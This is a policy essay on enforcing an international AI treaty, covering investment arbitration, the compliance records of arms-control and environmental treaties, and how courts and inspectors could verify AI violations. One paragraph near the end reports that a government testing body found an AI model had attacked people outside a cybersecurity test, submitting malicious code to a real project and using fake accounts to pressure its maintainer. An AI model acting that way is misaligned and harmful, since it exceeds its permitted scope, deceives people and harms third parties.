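Defenders of the system start by arguing that it replaced military pressure from investors' home governments. In 1902, for example, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports to make its government pay their citizens' claims. Arbitration lets a company press its claim without military force, before a tribunal that the host government doesn't control.

States also win many of the cases. In the year to June 2026, ICSID tribunals upheld a claim at least partly in 37% of the cases they decided. They rejected every claim on the merits in 40%, declined jurisdiction in 18% and dismissed 5% as plainly without merit (HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026)). The year before, investors won at least partly in 57% of decided cases, so one year's figures are weak evidence. Investors and states settled or discontinued 37% of the cases that ended in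 2026, sometimes with a payment to the investor.

Arbitrators can even rule on disputes that interstate courts cannot. The ICJ could not rule on whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine was lawful. But Ukrainian companies that lost petrol stations and an electricity network in Crimea won awards of about $34 million and $208 million against Russia, and Troutman Pepper Locke reports that American courts have let them pursue enforcement. The arbitrators did not have to decide who owned Crimea, and their awards did not make Russia leave it.

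Critics reply that a government can only lose or break even. An investor can sue the state, but the state usually can't bring a claim against the investor under the treaty, and even winning can be expensive, as Australia found.

### Regulatory chill

The most serious criticism is that governments may avoid useful regulation because they fear investors will bring claims against them. Researchers call this regulatory chill, and it is hard to measure because there is little record of laws that nobody proposed.

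New Zealand provides some of the clearest evidence that legal challenges can delay regulation. Its government announced in 2013 that it would wait for the challenges to Australia's tobacco law to be resolved before putting its own into effect, and parliament did not pass the law until 2016, after Australia had won. For a 2016 study, Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials and others familiar with policymaking in Ontario, Canada, and reported that ministries there had changed how they vetted proposals to take account of trade and investment law.

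Some evidence points the other way. Christine Côté, in a 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, looked for an effect on health, safety and environmental regulation and found little sign of one. Australia and Uruguay kept their tobacco rules while Philip Morris was suing them. New Zealand eventually adopted its law too, so the claim only delayed regulation there. A similar delay would do more harm in frontier AI because developers replace their models so quickly. Fear of a claim would probably also most influence governments that already doubted whether a rule was worthwhile, as many do about AI.

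### Could an AI treaty use private claims and seizure?

Spain's first payment suggests that the threat of seizing assets can make a reluctant government pay, though in Argentina's case the threat seems to have sometimes made little difference. The power to seize assets would therefore probably improve compliance with an AI treaty somewhat, but only for rulings that a state can satisfy with money.

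Relying on monetary awards would be a serious limitation in an AI treaty. If a government let a developer exceed a compute limit, the other parties would want the training to stop. An award of $218 million would be small compared with the cost of a large data centre, and a government that expected a military advantage might be willing to pay it. A treaty could set much higher penalties, but these would give states more reason to refuse to join.

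The exits also suggest that companies' right to challenge public policies before arbitrators provoked governments more than the seizure of property did. Bolivia left ICSID without having lost an award, the claimants against South Africa received no damages, and India's 2011 defeat cost it only a few million dollars. An AI treaty might therefore let only governments or the treaty's council bring a case, while still requiring each member's courts to collect any penalty the tribunal ordered.

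A smaller country would still run a risk if its courts seized American or Chinese property. Under a 2023 law, China's courts can give a foreign state less immunity if that state's courts do the same to China. The United States has other ways to retaliate. Many governments would probably narrow their enforcement laws rather than let a judge start such a confrontation.

### How an investor could challenge an AI safety rule

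Investment treaties could also make AI safety commitments harder to keep. Suppose a state joins an AI treaty and limits training runs on its territory, and a foreign company has just built a data centre there for larger ones. The company might demand compensation under an older investment treaty. To win, it would have to prove several things:

- *That a treaty protects it.* The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, but China has more than a hundred with other countries. A company can also invest through a subsidiary in a third country, although the Philip Morris case shows that it must do so before it can foresee the dispute.
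- *That it has an investment in the country.* A data centre would qualify. So might loans, leases, permits and rights to connect to the electricity grid, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which often represents claimants. A developer that only sold access to its model from abroad would have a weaker case.
- *That the state broke a promise in the treaty.* White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* identifies three likely grounds: that the rule was arbitrary or disproportionate, that it treated local companies better, or that it amounted to expropriation by destroying the investment's value.
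- *That the breach caused a loss it can measure.* The tribunal would have to estimate what the data centre would have earned without the limit.

Expropriation would be difficult to prove, because the owner of a data centre that cannot host large training runs can still rent it out to run existing models. The owner would have a better chance if the state had promised the owner in writing that it could train models of a certain size, or had exempted a local developer from the limit. Such an exemption is quite likely, since governments often want to restrain foreign AI companies and promote their own.

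Tribunals have given states considerable freedom to protect the public. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), arbitrators rejected a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a petrol additive. The ban followed a scientific study and did not discriminate. In 2016 another tribunal upheld Uruguay's tobacco rules and accepted that Uruguay could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty without doing its own research. An AI treaty might help a small state in the same way, especially if an international scientific panel had endorsed the limit. But there is much less agreement about the dangers of frontier AI than about those of smoking.

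A government might also plead national security, but the result would be hard to predict. India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas, partly to keep the radio spectrum for its armed forces. Devas's investors sued under different treaties. One tribunal rejected India's security defence. Another attributed 60% of the cancellation to security needs and reduced the damages, according to White & Case.

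### Claims that companies have filed or threatened

Technology companies have brought few investment treaty claims so far, but *Tech disputes and investment treaty arbitration*, by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, expects more as regulation grows (BIICL's *Tech disputes and investment treaty arbitration* (2026)). White & Case list four recent disputes over technology:

| Investor | Measure | Stage reported in 2026 |
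|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | Sweden's exclusion of the company from its 5G networks | Arbitration under way since 2022 |
| Wingtech (China) | Dutch intervention in the chipmaker Nexperia | Notice of dispute |
| Hikvision (China) | Canada's order to the camera maker to cease operations | Threatened claim |
| Investors in Coupang (US) | South Korea's treatment of the retailer after a data breach | Notices of dispute |

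None of these investors is challenging an AI safety rule. Huawei's case is the closest, because Sweden restricted a foreign company's technology to prevent a future security risk. If Huawei won substantial damages, governments would have more reason to worry about restricting foreign AI systems. An award for Sweden would reassure them, though other tribunals would not have to follow it.

States could also face claims for regulating too little. Lentner (2025) suggests that copyright holders might sue a state that lets developers train models on their work, since many investment treaties protect intellectual property.

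### How to prevent such claims

The simplest solution is for the members of an AI treaty to agree that their investors may not bring claims over measures that carry it out. The clause should cover investment treaties they have already signed, including those that have ended but still protect investors through a survival clause. The EU governments that ended their treaties with one another in 2020 cancelled the survival clauses too. The wording should be explicit because, in cases against Spain, arbitrators have usually rejected the argument that EU law overrides an investment treaty, and courts in other countries have enforced their awards.

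Such a clause could not bind a state outside the AI treaty, so that state's investors would keep their rights unless members renegotiated their investment treaties with it. Several existing agreements offer models for the new terms. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, lets a government block investors' claims over tobacco control. The 2015 trade agreement between China and Australia bars claims over non-discriminatory measures that serve public health, safety or certain other public aims.

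The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea goes furthest on security, because arbitrators must find that the security exception applies whenever a government invokes it. A clause like this would undermine an AI treaty, but in an investment treaty it would protect a state that wanted to impose limits. It could also protect a government that called an ordinary trade barrier a security measure.

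A narrower exclusion would avoid some of that abuse, but AI safety is harder to define than tobacco control. A restriction on foreign chips might reduce a real danger, help a local manufacturer or do both. The drafters could limit the exclusion to measures that the AI treaty requires or that its council has approved. A government that went further than the treaty would still risk a claim.

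## How arms-control and environmental treaties deal with suspected cheating

Arms-control and environmental treaties resemble a limit on frontier AI more closely than trade or investment agreements do. Their members promise to forgo something they could otherwise do, and one member's breach can endanger all the others without directly injuring any of them. Governments seldom go to court over these treaties. Most of the treaties rely instead on a non-compliance procedure run by a council or committee.

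### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned the production, possession and use of chemical weapons since 1997. It had 193 parties in December 2025, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*.

A government that suspects another can ask it for an explanation, and the other must answer within ten days. The suspecting government can also send its question through the 41-member Executive Council, and if its doubts remain after 60 days, it can call a special session of the whole membership. *Article XI*, part of a draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, shortens the ten-day deadline to five.

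The strongest tool is the challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can demand that inspectors visit any site in another party's territory, and the accused state may get only 12 hours' notice of their arrival. That state cannot refuse, though it can cover up equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing before they can enter the site.

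The inspectors report facts, and the Council decides whether they amount to a breach. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised negotiators on the treaty, calls this a political process and explains that such decisions need a two-thirds majority of the Council (*Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2019). Under *Article XII* of the Convention, the full membership can suspend a state's rights if it misses a Council deadline. The members can also recommend joint measures against the state, and must refer the most serious cases to the UN. A dispute can go to the ICJ only if both sides agree.

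No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. Trapp suggests that governments worried about Syria thought the political risks were too high and feared that a failed inspection would discredit the procedure. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and looks reckless if the inspectors find nothing.

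The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as its director-general reminded members in OPCW (2025). An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting inspectors open an inquiry on their own authority. It could also make short-notice visits routine, so that no government would have to accuse another to trigger one.

The Council has preferred to avoid the word "violation" when dealing with powerful members. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. Members had agreed in advance that the two would set new target dates, report regularly and receive visits from the Council. Trapp notes that this decision mentioned compliance only in its preamble and did not invoke the article on sanctions. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The Council's patience was probably sensible, since both countries were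 destroying their weapons openly and had been delayed mainly by cost and technical problems.

Russia has been harder to deal with when it denies the facts. In October 2021, 45 governments used the ten-day procedure to ask it about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own. In November 2023 it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, so it lost its seat without members having to find that it had broken the treaty.

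### Syria's loss of voting rights

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. International teams removed the stockpile Syria declared, but reports of new chemical attacks soon followed.

In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. After the team blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate, and the team closed in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to create their own investigation team. Some states that voted against this argued that it amounted to amending the Chemical Weapons Convention.

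The new team reported in April 2020 on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried them out. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them, but Syria did neither. On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's members adopted *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), which took away Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to SpaceWar. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against.

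*States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that the OPCW had never suspended a member before Syria. The suspension came four years after the attacks, and Syria lost little that it valued. In November 2023, OPCW members also called on governments to stop selling Syria materials and equipment for making poison gas. AP reported that the vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions. President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not disclose its weapons.

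After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, gave them documents and, in June 2026, corrected Syria's declaration. On 9 July, the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026).

The 2021 decision required Syria to complete everything demanded of it before its rights were restored. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues raised by the inspectors were still open. In November 2025 the members had avoided this condition by letting the Council restore the rights in view of "any progress made", while declaring that the decision set no precedent. A court bound by the original condition would have found this harder. The flexibility seems reasonable here, because the new government had not carried out the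 attacks and had a good reason to keep cooperating, but a great power could use it to bargain its way out of a penalty.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If the inspectors find a problem, they report it to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The board decides whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement and, if so, reports it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

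The NPT has no dispute clause. The standard safeguards agreement provides for arbitration, but it excludes disputes about the board's finding that the agency cannot rule out diversion. An accused state therefore cannot delay a referral by asking arbitrators to review that finding.

In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples at North Korea's Yongbyon site and concluded that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it explains which "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

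That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February. The Council expressed concern but did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

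Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Nobody has asked a court to rule on the question, and by 2006 a ruling would have made little practical difference. The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, but the agency could not make North Korea open the two sites, and the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions, made little effort to do so.

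### Iran and the sanctions that returned automatically

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 over its nuclear programme. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit enrichment, and the Council lifted most of the sanctions. The Western governments in the deal worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them.

The negotiators solved this by making the return of sanctions the default. Any government in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach without first proving it to a neutral body. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. The United States, Britain or France could veto such a vote. Diplomats call this mechanism "snapback". Its designers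 meant it to be immune to a Russian or Chinese veto, according to CBS News.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. When the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most Council members said the United States had given up that right by leaving. The IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month.

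Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism on 28 August, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They offered to delay if Iran gave inspectors full access, accounted for about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and negotiated with the United States. Iran offered only limited access. In September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed. According to a UN summary of the meeting, the American delegate noted that the old measures would now return without further action. Russia and China proposed allowing more time, but nine members voted against the proposal and two abstained.

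Six sets of sanctions returned on 28 September, a month after the notice. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to RFE/RL (2025). Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst quoted in the same article, thought the real test would be whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts that used to track violations. At later Council meetings, Russia and China still disputed that the sanctions were in force, according to UN transcripts.

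The mechanism overcame the veto, as its designers had promised, but it could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions. It also failed to deter Iran from breaking the deal, perhaps partly because the United States had already taken away much of what Iran stood to lose.

The return of sanctions did not settle the dispute. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, had said parliament would pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave. After two rounds of war, it is hard to know how much the sanctions contributed to the push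 to leave.

An AI treaty could use the same idea with chips. Suppose members sold advanced chips to one another under licences that lapsed 30 days after a formal complaint unless the members voted to renew them. The accused state would have to win that vote, and no single ally could block the penalty. A rival could complain without good grounds, so the drafters might require a report from inspectors first. The penalty would also work only if the states that make the chips stopped deliveries when a licence lapsed.

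### Treaties between the United States and Russia

Under their arms-control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with suspected cheating themselves, without judges. Each side monitored the other with satellites and, from the late 1980s, through inspections. A government that suspected a breach raised it in a joint commission that met in private. The commission had no chairman from a third country and took no votes, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed.

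Diplomatic pressure sometimes worked. In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over facts. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2013 the United States complained to Russia about a new cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials later said that Russia had tested it from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. They argued that the tests together had produced a banned missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of deploying launchers in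 Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty expired in 2001. In January 2019 Russia displayed the canister of the disputed 9M729 missile in Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American diplomats stayed away because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its container. In February the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

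Neutral experts might have helped if both governments had given them test data, but neither wanted to. The United States would have revealed what its satellites and sensors could detect, and Russia would have had to share the missile's design. Both also had less reason to save the treaty than in 1987, because China, which was not a member, had built hundreds of missiles of the banned type.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, had a better record for over a decade. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia then refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used. Putin had offered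 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did, but President Trump preferred to seek a new treaty, and none was ready.

An AI agreement between the United States and China might well start with a private commission of this sort, since both governments could discuss secrets there. The commission would help clear up misunderstandings, but in the INF dispute, six years of meetings did not establish how far one missile flew.

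### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Another government, the treaty's secretariat or the failing state itself can report a suspected failure to comply, which goes to an Implementation Committee of ten member states. The committee looks for the cause and proposes a remedy, and the annual meeting of all the parties decides what to do. The parties can start with technical and financial help. If that does not work, they can issue a caution and then suspend privileges, such as the right to trade in the controlled chemicals or to receive aid.

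In 1995 Russia warned the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its economy had shrunk drastically, and its factories could not afford to convert. The parties agreed to support international funding for the conversion, but asked for detailed data in return and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals to a few neighbouring states. Russia objected strongly to the trade restrictions, but it took the money, supplied the data and stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

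The protocol also forbids members to trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not joined. This gave hesitant governments a reason to sign, because a country that stayed out would have lost its suppliers and customers. All UN members have now joined.

Scientists can often detect a treaty breach without the violator's help. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been close to zero, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and campaigners found factories there using the gas to make foam. China closed the illegal plants it found, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The parties to the Montreal Protocol never formally declared China in breach. Neighbouring countries could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it releases no gas that they could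 measure.

The record is impressive, but it probably makes the procedure look more effective than it was, because chemical companies had affordable substitutes for most uses. AI developers have no substitute for training compute that would let them give up large runs without losing much, and a state that fell behind might not accept money as compensation.

### The Kyoto Protocol and Canada's exit

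The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had the most court-like body of all these treaties. The protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. Teams of experts reviewed each country's figures and could refer problems to a compliance committee, which had one branch to advise and another to enforce. The enforcement branch had ten members, who needed legal experience and served as individuals rather than as delegates. It heard the accused state, published its reasons and applied penalties fixed in advance. The state could appeal to the treaty's full membership only if it claimed the procedure had been unfair.

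The branch handled accounting failures well. In April 2008 it found that Greece lacked a reliable system for measuring its emissions and barred it from trading emission permits. Greece repaired the system and could trade again by November. The branch later took similar action against several other countries, including Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine.

The penalty for missing the main target was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would have 130 million deducted from its allowance in the next period. But governments had yet to negotiate that period's limits, so a country facing the deduction could ask for a looser target to offset it. It could also decline a new target altogether, as Japan and Russia did. The protocol also required an amendment to make such penalties legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

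Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol, and said that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the end of the period in which Canada had to meet its target, and the protocol's enforcement branch never ruled on its excess emissions.

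### Leaving before the penalty arrives

North Korea and Canada both left their treaties when staying would have meant facing the consequences of a breach. Once a state has withdrawn, the treaty's own committee or inspectors usually lose their authority over it.

A longer notice period helps if the procedure can finish within it. Canada had to wait a year and still escaped, because nobody could judge its emissions until the commitment period ended. Finke proposes four months for an AI treaty, which is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 agreements in the sample he cites. He chose it so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up, which is a real concern. But it would also let a member leave before inspectors finished investigating it.

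The drafters could instead discourage states from leaving. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer leaves the NPT. Chip exporters could write the same condition into their contracts, though collecting chips from an unwilling government would be difficult. Stopping repairs, software updates and new deliveries would be easier. A treaty could also require a state under investigation to accept inspections until the case ends, even if its withdrawal notice period ends first.

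### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Could others establish the breach? | What the violator could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, chemical weapons | Yes, after attacks, but not the hidden stocks | Votes and offices | No change until the government fell |
| North Korea, NPT | Partly, until it expelled the inspectors | Aid and trade | It left and built bombs |
| Iran, 2015 deal | Yes, while inspectors had access | Relief from UN sanctions | Sanctions returned, followed by another war |
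| Russia, INF Treaty | Not to both sides' satisfaction | American restraint on the same missiles | The treaty ended |
| Russia, Montreal Protocol | Yes, Russia reported it | Funding and exports | Production ended five years late |
| Greece, Kyoto Protocol | Yes, through expert review | Permit trading | Greece complied within seven months |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | Yes, from its own figures | Little, once it decided to leave | It left |

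A clear, measurable duty helps but is not enough to secure compliance. Canada's own reports showed its emissions, but this did not change the outcome. In both of the clear successes in the table, the state wanted something the other members controlled. Greece wanted to trade permits and Russia needed money to convert its factories, whereas Assad had little use for a vote at the OPCW.

Two governments can bargain quickly, and either can answer a breach in kind, but when they disagree about the facts, there are no other members who could decide by majority. The Montreal Protocol, which had many members but few companies making the chemicals it controlled, is perhaps the more useful pattern. Frontier AI resembles it in that a handful of developers train the largest models and even fewer companies make the most advanced chips.

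The successful cases were also those in which states had the least to give up. Neither Greece nor Russia had to surrender a weapon. A compute agreement would set clearer numerical limits than most arms treaties, and other states could withhold something valuable from violators. But a government that expected a decisive military advantage from AI would have more to give up, so its case would be closer to North Korea's than to Greece's.

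### Would courts have done better?

The small role of courts is weak evidence that they would fail, because governments hardly ever let them hear such disputes. The ozone and climate treaties let each party accept the ICJ's jurisdiction or arbitration in advance, and very few have. The nuclear powers had obvious reasons to avoid judges who might demand to see secret evidence or rule against them. The ICJ never reached the merits of the Marshall Islands' cases over nuclear disarmament.

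A related case got further. In 2018, Iran used a 1955 friendship treaty to sue the United States over the sanctions that followed the American exit from the nuclear deal. That October, the ICJ ordered the United States to stop blocking trade in food, medicine and aircraft safety parts. The United States announced the same day that it would leave the friendship treaty. This fits the earlier pattern of great powers losing in court and then withdrawing the consent that allowed the claim.

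Inspectors and committees also have practical advantages over courts, because they can step in early and help a state that is trying to comply but struggling. A court would need the same inspectors to establish the facts, and in Syria or North Korea its judgment would have met the same refusal and the same vetoes. But politics can override the evidence in a committee. The states that sided with Russia at the OPCW did not change their position on Syria after the investigators reported.

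Courts might have been most useful for the legal questions that these bodies left open, such as whether North Korea's one day of notice counted, whether the OPCW's members could create an investigation team by majority vote, and whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. None of these questions depends on secret evidence, and governments still disagree about the last one. The IAEA can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on legal questions within its work, and the OPCW can do so with the General Assembly's permission, but neither has asked about these disputes. An AI treaty could leave suspected violations to inspectors and a council, and send questions of interpretation to a court. The court would have a short deadline, and penalties would stay in force while it decided.

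## Whether judges could establish the facts of an AI violation in time

It would be hard to divide the work between inspectors and a court, because many disputes would involve both facts and interpretation. Judges can't decide whether a second training run counts towards a compute limit until they know what the developer did. They might also have to weigh evidence that engineers disagree about, possibly after the developer has replaced the model.

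### How courts have handled disputed science

In the pulp mill case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice (2010) avoided the hardest technical question. Argentina claimed that waste from the mill was polluting the river the two countries share, and both sides filed large amounts of scientific evidence. Argentina used a three-dimensional model of the river and about a year of sonar measurements, while the mill's owner had used a two-dimensional model. The court saw "no need" to examine which approach was sounder. It asked instead whether the mill's waste had exceeded the water quality limits set by the two countries' joint river commission, and found no proof that it had.

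The Court also left the burden of proof with Argentina, which had argued that Uruguay should have to show the mill was harmless. The judges did expect a defendant to provide relevant evidence it held. By the same reasoning, a state that complained about a dangerous AI model would have to prove the danger, mostly from records held by the other side's developers.

Some of the scientists had spoken at the hearings as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not question them as witnesses. *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argued that no ordinary court could choose between such river models without help. The two judges wanted the Court to appoint its own experts, as its statute allows, or to have the parties' experts cross-examined. They also criticised its past use of "experts fantômes", specialists who advise the judges privately and whose advice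 the parties never see. *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* added that an expert inquiry would have given both governments more confidence in the Court's technical findings.

The criticism is persuasive, but the majority's shortcut was sensible in that case because neither government had told the Court that the commission's limits were inadequate. No international body has set comparable limits for AI models.

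The Court used a different method when Australia sued Japan over whaling in the Antarctic. A 1946 treaty lets governments permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that Japan's programme did not qualify. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) explains that the judges asked only whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to Japan's stated aims. They declined to define scientific research or assess the merit of those aims.

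They concluded that it was not. Japan planned to take 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but in seven seasons it caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and it never changed its targets. By its own calculations, even the planned samples of these species were too small. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's aims. The Court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke the permits.

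Mangel, one of Australia's expert witnesses, describes the case in *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice* (2016). The judges rejected his definition of a scientific programme but agreed that Japan had not explained how it chose its minke sample. *The ICJ Whaling Case* criticises the Court for relying on an unstated definition of science while denying that it had one.

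A court could examine a developer's safety testing in the same way. If a company said it had tested its model to make sure it could not help anyone build a biological weapon, but had tested only an earlier version than the one it released, judges could see the problem without a technical background. The method is better at exposing careless or dishonest testing than at finding danger, so a developer with thorough paperwork could pass even if its model was dangerous.

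World Trade Organization panels consult scientists more readily. According to Al-Khasawneh and Simma, a panel usually appoints three to six experts, who answer questions in writing and then discuss their answers with both governments at a joint meeting. In a case over European approvals of genetically modified crops, the panel consulted experts even though the parties had agreed that doing so was unnecessary.

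Choosing experts can cause a dispute. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a panel in a dispute over hormone-treated beef should not have relied on two scientists who had taken part in the international risk assessments at issue. An AI tribunal would often face this problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them or the governments that test them.

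### How long cases take

| Case | Ruling | Time from complaint to ruling |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ, *Ukraine v. Russia* (2022) | Provisional measures | 18 days |
| ICJ, pulp mills (2006) | Refusal of provisional measures | 70 days |
| WTO, genetically modified crops (2003–2006) | Panel report | 40 months |
| ICJ, whaling (2010–2014) | Final judgment | 46 months |
| ICJ, pulp mills (2006–2010) | Final judgment | 47 months |
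| *Philip Morris v. Australia* (2011–2015) | Award on whether the case could proceed | 49 months |
| *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2010–2016) | Final award | 76 months |

AI developers work much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. If another state had sued over Opus 4 on the day of its release and the case had taken as long as the whaling dispute, the judgment would come in March 2029. The pace was no slower in 2026. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by 9 September (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*) and Mythos 5.2 by 11 November, when Mowshowitz reviewed its safety documentation (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

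In the whaling case, the main written arguments and the judges' deliberations caused more delay than expert evidence. According to the International Court of Justice's records, the two governments took 21 months to file those arguments, and the judges deliberated for more than eight months after the last hearing. The exchange of expert statements and written replies took 46 days. A court with strict deadlines and fewer pages to read could therefore rule much sooner and still use expert evidence.

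Judges can order provisional measures quickly enough to be useful, but they have to rule before examining most of the evidence. In July 2006 the Court refused Argentina's request to stop construction of the pulp mill, because it did not think construction would settle the matter in advance. According to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010), the mill had been operating since November 2007 by the time of the judgment. The Court then held that Uruguay could build at its own risk once the treaty's negotiation period had ended. The same approach would be more dangerous for AI, because a government can close a mill but may be unable to recover every copy of a model's weights. Drafters who wanted training to wait for a ruling would have to say so in the treaty.

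A technical body can work faster than a court. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked people outside a cybersecurity test. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI published its first report on 4 August and a fuller investigation on 23 October, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 before the investigation was finished.

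### Duties that inspectors can measure

Some violations would take little scientific evidence to prove. If a treaty required governments to report a training run 30 days before it began, a tribunal could compare the date on the report with the date the run started.

Limits on chips and compute would require inspectors, and two reports describe what they could check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how the United States and China might check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

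| What a state claims | How others could check | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its declared chips are where it says | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Now | The state must let them in |
| Its chips have not moved | The chips report their own location | After chip security improves | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| A training run happened as described | Inspectors repeat parts of it in a data centre both sides trust | After further research | The state might supply code or data designed to deceive them |
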